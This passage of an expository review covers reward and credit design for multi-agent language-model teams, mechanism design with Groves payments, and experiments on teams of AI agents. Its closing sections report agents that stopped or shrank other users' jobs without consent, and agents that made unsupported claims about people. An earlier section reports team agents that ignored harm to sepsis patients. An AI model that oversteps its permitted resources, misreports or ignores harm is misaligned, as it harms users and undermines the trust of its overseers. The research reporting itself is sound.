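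With two agents, this arrangement takes only ten messages (two helper messages and eight answers), whereas eight separate runs of the team take 16. In longer chains the number of messages grows quickly, because every continuation needs a new message from each later agent. With ten agents, four alternatives per message and four continuations of each alternative, C3 has to generate 40 alternatives and 720 later messages, compared with ten messages for one ordinary run.

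### How reliable the reruns are

On a two-agent team, Chen and colleagues compared C3's credit for each message with a reference computed from 16 fresh continuations of that message. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained to predict each message's score reached only 0.29, and training it on four times as much data did not close the gap. Rerunning also gave better credit than prediction in the wildfire simulator.

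Chen and colleagues tested reliability by splitting the continuations of each opening message in half and measuring how well the two halves agreed on the ranking. Reliability fell sharply in longer chains.

| Team | Agreement between halves | Variance of the messages' true values | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
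| 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

If single scores after a given message have variance σ², the noise in one message's credit has variance σ²n/(c(n − 1)), which does not include the number of agents. The main problem in the long chains is the opening message's small effect on the final score. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the question, and the other nine can make up for a poor restatement. By the figures in the table, C3 would need about 65 continuations per message in that chain to reduce the noise to the size of the true differences, compared with one or two in the two-agent team. Low learnability therefore remains a problem even when the credit is exact, though leaving an agent untrained may be harmless if its messages barely matter.

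C3's advantage in training depended on how much the agents could write. Chen and colleagues trained two-agent teams with C3, MAGRPO and MAPPO, which uses a central critic. With a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per message, C3 scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500, MAGRPO 74.5 and MAPPO 69.3, averaged over five training runs. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 scored 89.5 per cent and MAPPO 88.9, while the untrained team scored 88.5. MAGRPO reached 89.0 before its training collapsed. Part of C3's lead under the short limit may therefore come from learning to finish answers within it. C3's advantage in computation is clearer than its advantage in accuracy, since it used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO under the longer limit.

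*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026. Of these, only C3 explicitly estimated how the result would change if one message were different.

### Estimating credit without more scoring

C3 has to score every continuation. This takes almost no resources when a program compares a number with the right answer, but a lot when scoring means running long tests, asking another model or using a robot. COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, uses only the scores of the original runs to estimate the average-baseline payoff for agents that act in sequence.

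COSAC starts by fitting a simple model of the team's score, in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount:

f(a₁, …, a_K) = φ₁(a₁) + … + φ_K(a_K)

It fits these amounts by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. The agents then write new continuations of the recorded runs, and the model estimates their scores. The credit for agent k's action has two parts:

A_k = [φ_k(a_k) − E φ_k] + Σ (E[φ_j | a_k] − E φ_j)

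The sum runs over the later agents j, and every average E is conditional on the earlier agents' actions. The first part is the direct effect of the action, and the second is its indirect effect through the later agents' responses. Earlier agents' contributions are the same whatever agent k does, so they cancel.

The helper and solver example illustrates the two parts. Suppose a careful answer is right 90 per cent of the time and a hasty one 50 per cent. The solver is always careful after a useful message and careful half the time after a vague one, so its success rates are 90 and 70 per cent, as before. The helper's message has no direct effect, but its indirect effect is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 if it is useful and 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 if it is vague. After a vague message, the solver gets a direct credit of 0.2 for a careful answer and −0.2 for a hasty one.

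COSAC updates the agents in the order they act. When it updates an agent, the later agents have not changed since the recorded runs, so their new continuations reflect how they responded in those runs. Other methods correct for changes in teammates by reweighting old runs, and the noise from these weights can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated.

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on simulated teams in which each agent chooses one of four actions after seeing the earlier ones. With 16 agents, the mean squared error of its credit was 30 times lower than MAGRPO's and about half of C3's. The next table shows how much reward the teams missed while learning, on a normalised scale where lower is better. All the methods had the same number of scored runs. HA-GRPO reweights old runs.

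| Method | 2 agents | 6 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.263 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.102 |

COSAC overtook the shared score as teams grew, but its gain in learning was much smaller than its gain in accuracy. With ten agents, it missed 18 per cent less reward than MAGRPO did. C3 did badly because its reruns used most of the scored runs and left fewer for updates. The comparison would look different if scoring were unlimited and writing messages were the main constraint, because COSAC also has to generate continuations.

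### When agents' contributions interact

Adding up agents' separate contributions fails, as it does in VDN, when the value of one agent's action depends on another's. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents each choose one of four numbers. The team gets 1 if both numbers are odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. COSAC with separate contributions missed more reward than MAGRPO (0.144 against 0.104). When the model also included a term for every pair of actions, COSAC missed 0.084. The number of such terms grows from 16 for two agents with four actions each to 720 for ten agents.

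Deshmukh and colleagues also trained four small language models to answer ten science questions in turn. COSAC had its clearest advantage when the score depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer, averaging 0.721 over training, compared with 0.663 for MAGRPO and 0.564 for C3. When the score depended on how many agents were individually right, COSAC was only slightly ahead during training, and MAGRPO had a slightly higher final score. The researchers chose questions on which the agents initially disagreed and measured progress on those same questions, so the results show how fast the teams learned, not how well they would answer new questions.

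The team in the coding test had a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser. Only the final program got a score, the share of tests it passed. COSAC needs a limited set of actions, so it sorted each agent's messages into groups with similar meanings and fitted values for the groups and for pairs of groups. In one round of training, the team wrote 12 programs and COSAC generated 192 continuations. C3 would have had to test a program from each continuation, while COSAC tested only the original 12.

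Over ten programming tasks, the average score during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with MAGRPO. COSAC's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was 61 per cent smaller, but one task accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement. Without that task, the shortfall was 24 per cent smaller. COSAC scored higher on four tasks, lower on four and tied on two.

The two methods also reached the same final score in 22 of 30 paired runs, so COSAC's advantage was mainly in speed.

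### Responsibility for safety in a team

Training payoffs are only one influence on how a team behaves. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found on 12 tasks that teams of language models can behave less ethically than a single model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and for remedies. They tested only instructions and team structure, not payoffs. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models without further training.

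In the main task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching enough of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

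With three of the five models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. It was 5 points or less for the other two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which an agent that would step in if it worked alone leaves the problem to its teammates. Coders often kept to their own part, never tested the whole program, or noticed missed cases and left them to others. To measure the effect, the researchers recorded whether any agent in a run tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, then checked how much of each safety gain these three behaviours could explain statistically.

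| Change to the plain team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Written safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The 84 per cent is a statistical association, and it may be too high. A language model labelled the behaviours after seeing how many cases each program had missed. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

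The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, with a safety document. Unlike the lead, the document seems to work by making the coders more cautious in their own parts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either.

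The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker in a task where agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents ranged from 3 to 17 points and was smallest for Mythos Preview. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Using the lead and the document together again worked best, though a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6.

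A coder that ignores a fault outside its own part resembles a free-rider, but the cause may be different. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm. Their experiments don't show whether a shared score in training produced this habit or whether a difference payoff would remove it. Testing that would require training teams with different payoffs, and the designer would first need a G that weighs missed sepsis cases against the cost of treatment.

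## Agents whose goals the designer cannot set

People, firms and the software agents that act for them have their own goals. The designer can't write their payoffs and can only add incentives, such as payments and fines.

The designer may also not know what people want. If G includes how much each person values an outcome, the designer has to ask them, and they may gain by lying. Wolpert and Tumer note that a designer who builds the agents already knows what they want, and so doesn't need auctions or other ways of getting honest answers. Economists study these methods for agents the designer did not build, in a field called mechanism design.

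### Paying for honest reports

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asked how the head of a firm could get division managers to report truthfully. The head uses the reports to divide a shared resource, so a manager who exaggerates may get more of it. Groves's solution makes each manager's pay depend on how well the other divisions can expect to do.

Write vᵢ(k) for the true value of decision k to agent i, and wᵢ(k) for the value that the agent reports. The designer chooses the decision k* with the highest total reported value. With the Groves payment, agent i's payoff is

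vᵢ(k*) + Σ wⱼ(k*) − hᵢ

The sum runs over the other agents j, and hᵢ can be any amount that depends only on their reports. The designer chooses the decision k that maximises wᵢ(k) + Σ wⱼ(k). If the agent is honest, wᵢ equals vᵢ, so the designer maximises the sum of the first two terms of the agent's payoff. A false report can't raise that sum or change hᵢ, so the agent can't do better than report honestly, whatever the others report.

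The first two terms add up to the total value, using the other agents' reported values. The payoff is this total minus a baseline that the agent can't influence, so it has the same form as a difference payoff, except that the agent chooses a report instead of an action.

A common choice for hᵢ is the highest total value the others could have had if agent i's wishes did not count. As *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, each agent then pays exactly the harm it causes the others. Suppose an item is worth 10 to Ann and 7 to Ben. If both are honest, Ann gets the item and pays 7, the value Ben loses.

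| Ann's report | Ben's report | Who gets the item | Total true value | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | Ann | 10 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | Ann | 10 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | Ben | 7 | 0 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| 10 | 12 | Ben | 7 | 0 | 7 − 10 = −3 |

If Ann reports 6, her payoff and the total value both fall by 3. If Ben reports 12, he also loses 3. This mechanism is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) describes it as a member of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves family.

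### How far the likeness goes

Difference payoffs and payoffs with Groves payments are aligned for the same reason, but they solve different problems. A difference payoff works with any G that the designer can calculate, whereas Groves payments require G to be the sum of the agents' values for the outcome, plus any value the designer places on it, all in the same unit as the payments. An auctioneer who cares about revenue has a different G, and might regret that Ann paid 7 when she would have paid almost 10.

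The baselines also differ. A clamped baseline uses the recorded history, while the baseline in Ann and Ben's auction is the value of a new decision, the one that would be best for the others if the agent were absent.

The designer has fewer payoffs to choose from when agents have private values. Many payoffs are aligned with a known G, but *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) notes that for several decision problems, only Groves payments both lead to the best decision and make honesty each agent's best choice. Unlike rovers, people can also refuse to take part. An honest bidder in the auction has no reason to refuse, because they never end up with less than 0.

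Tumer and colleagues understate the overlap with Groves's mechanism. They write that it applies only to public resources, such as a lighthouse, where one agent's use doesn't affect another's, but Groves's extended example divides a scarce resource among competing enterprises.

### What managers reported in an experiment

Like alignment, the proof of honesty covers only changes by one agent at a time, so it does not rule out collusion. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, tested this with 198 students and university employees. Participants played division managers in pairs for ten rounds. Each learned their own division's productivity for that round and reported a figure to a computer, which split 120 units of a resource between the two divisions.

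Under the Groves payment, a manager earned a tenth of their own division's actual profit plus a tenth of the other division's reported profit. Suppose both divisions have a productivity of 1.8. If both managers report it honestly, each earns 8.4 points, and if both claim 2.1, each earns 10.2. But if only one exaggerates, the honest one earns 10.8, so neither has a selfish reason to keep an agreement to exaggerate.

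In practice, only 44 per cent of reports were truthful. When the managers could chat anonymously before reporting, the share fell to 21.5 per cent and the average misreport more than tripled. Their agreements lasted to the final round, although they were not binding. A different baseline might not help, because Arnold and colleagues note that some versions reward managers for jointly understating their figures.

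The simpler alternative was to pay each manager a tenth of the whole firm's actual profit, which is a team payoff on a smaller scale. This is weaker in theory because, according to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is a manager's best choice only if the other manager is honest too. But under this scheme chat helped the firm, because the managers used it to coordinate. They reached an equilibrium in 75 per cent of cases with chat and 30 per cent without. The firm earned more with profit sharing than with Groves payments, with or without chat. But a shared payoff is easy to learn from when there are only two managers, so the result may not carry over to a firm with hundreds of divisions.

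### Why a team cannot pay everyone in full

In the auction, Ann's payment of 7 has to go to someone other than the bidders. If Ann and Ben split it, Ben would get half of whatever he bid, so he could gain by bidding 9. The designer can return money without encouraging false reports only through refunds that don't depend on the recipient's own report.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a related limit for teams that divide their output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short derivation and then a full proof. Each of n agents chooses an effort aᵢ at a cost of cᵢ(aᵢ). Only the total output x is visible, so agent i receives a share sᵢ(x), and the shares must always add up to x. G is the output minus the total cost of effort.

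At the best efforts, a little more work by any agent adds exactly as much output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′

For the agent to choose that effort, its own extra reward must also equal the cost:

sᵢ′ · ∂x/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′

Both equations hold only if sᵢ′ = 1, so every agent must receive the whole of each extra unit of output. But the shares add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1 and cannot all equal 1 when there are two or more agents.

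Suppose output is the sum of the agents' efforts, and an effort of a costs an agent a²/2. G is highest when every agent chooses an effort of 1. If two agents share the output equally, each chooses 1/2, and G is 0.75 instead of 1. With ten agents, each chooses 1/10, and G is 0.95 instead of 5. Payoffs that add up to G unavoidably conflict with it in Holmström's teams, whereas on the freeway they only happened to.

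The derivation assumes that the shares change smoothly with output, but letting them jump doesn't help. If output falls slightly short, nobody can tell who slacked, so everyone's share has to fall by about the whole shortfall to deter slacking. Ten agents would together have to lose about ten times the missing output, but their combined shares can fall only by the missing output.

The team can escape the limit by giving up some of its output. In the two-agent example, an outsider could promise each agent 0.9 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If both do their part, each gains 0.4 after its costs, so neither wants to slack, and the outsider keeps 0.2. Holmström sees this as a reason for a team to have an outside principal. The scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which neither agent works, because neither would gain by starting alone.

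The limit does not apply to rewards inside a training program, because they are only numbers in an update rule and nobody has to fund them. Ten agents can each receive the whole of G. Groves similarly observes in a footnote that pay which serves only as "success indicators" need not add up to any fixed share of the organisation's payoff. The limit applies again when agents compensate each other with something scarce, such as money or computing time.

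### Does mechanism design neglect learnability?

Tumer and colleagues claim that mechanism design "does not address the 'learnability' issue". Their example is share options, which give a weak incentive in large companies, where one employee's effect is hard to see.

Economists usually attribute the same weakness to free-riding, as Chen (2025) does when reviewing the research in *Employee Stock Options*. Suppose an employee owns one ten-thousandth of a company and could add $10,000 to its value by working at the weekend. The employee would gain only $1, so might stay at home even if the effect of the work were perfectly visible. An employee who owned the whole company would have no reason to free-ride, but the share price would still move mainly for other reasons. A team payoff likewise gives a learning agent the full value of what it contributes, so the main problem with a team payoff is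 noise.

Evidence on company size fits both explanations. *Incentives, Targeting and Firm Performance* found that companies which granted options broadly performed better afterwards, mainly those with fewer employees. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) used a sample of 798 American companies. Those where most staff had options averaged 970 employees, and the rest averaged 10,032. But Oyer and Schaefer reject incentives as the reason for these plans. They estimate that the extra pay employees need for bearing the risk is often several orders of magnitude larger than the cost of the extra effort. They find it more plausible that options attract optimistic staff and keep them from leaving. So even in small companies, share options are a doubtful example of a payoff that works well.

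The claim about neglect is too broad, because economists have long studied noisy rewards. In Holmstrom's (1979) model, an employer sees only the result of a worker's effort, which also depends on chance. Noise matters in this model because it makes pay risky, and Holmstrom assumes the worker dislikes risk because otherwise noise would cause no difficulty. The worker also already knows how effort changes the chances of success, whereas a learning agent has to find this out. Even if an agent is indifferent to risk and cares only about its average payoff, it may still need hundreds of rounds to learn which of two actions is better.

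Tumer and colleagues are largely right about the older work on this narrower point. Groves leaves the strength of incentives out of his analysis and remarks that most economic theory does the same, assuming that if there is an extra penny to be earned, "a profit-maximizing producer will leap to garner it."

Later research does consider learning. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2017) adjusts a mechanism's rules so that a whole class of learning methods is guaranteed to converge. The guarantee concerns where the agents end up and doesn't measure how much of an agent's payoff depends on its own choice. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) studies which outcomes a designer can still achieve after people have learned how a mechanism works by using it repeatedly and trying different reports. It treats learning as a constraint on the designer.

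The budgeting experiment suggests that learnability matters for people too. Participants had 12 practice rounds, but some of those who couldn't chat still made false reports, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to incomplete understanding or concern for the other player. Participants could learn little from their payoffs about the benefit of honesty. For example, if both productivities are 1.8 and the other manager is honest, claiming 2.1 earns the same 8.4 points as telling the truth.

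### One agent per user

Software agents that act for different users now interact through shared calendars, budgets and code. In 77 scenarios, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that receives every user's requests with separate agents, one for each user, that can message each other.

The scenarios cover four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share a token budget too small to run all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want to merge code before a release deadline. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to rebook anyone they displace. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and the score is how often the plan meets one user's request. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models in the first three settings.

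| Setting | Measure | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Separate agents, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Separate agents, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

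In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents. Without messages, separate agents got 7 and 2 per cent of the possible value from the token budget. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 did better without messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent) in the episodes that both versions ran.

The agents followed instructions and did not train on payoffs, so the experiment can't test learnability. It can show whether they achieved their own users' goals and whether doing so served the group. Alignment was missing because each agent served one user and nobody gave them a common goal. The effect is clearest in code merging, where separate agents ranked pairs of changes correctly by value only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with at least 97 per cent for the coordinator. When the agents knew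 the release manager's priorities and a team lead told them which change to drop, they reached 97 per cent of the best value. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead.

In the other three settings, many agents failed even their own users, so they did not meet the first requirement. As teams sharing the token budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Teams also used tokens on jobs that never finished. Agents that were selfish but good at their task would have competed for the budget.

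Some agents in the clinic had all the facts about an urgent patient and still didn't book an appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' original scores.

Among the personal assistants, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view at checkout only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73 per cent of these episodes succeeded for Opus 5 and 62 per cent for Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 per cent when they were rerun without it.

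Separate agents also had less information than the coordinator, which explains part of the gap. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol received a patient's details over several calls, separate agents succeeded 56.9 per cent of the time and the coordinator 92.6 per cent. When each patient gave all the details in one call, the success rates were 92.8 and 96.8 per cent.

The scores do not measure some things users would care about. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes in which this happened usually scored higher, because the score counted only the value of finished work.

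Paliskara and colleagues did not test payments. A Groves payment for the token budget would charge each researcher for the value of the jobs that their own jobs displaced, which would give every agent a reason to rank its jobs honestly. It would help only if the agents responded to it and reported accurately. In the group bookings, more than half of the Claude teams' episodes included a claim about a person that the agent's information did not support. A payment rule alone also would not make an agent read its messages before it checks out.
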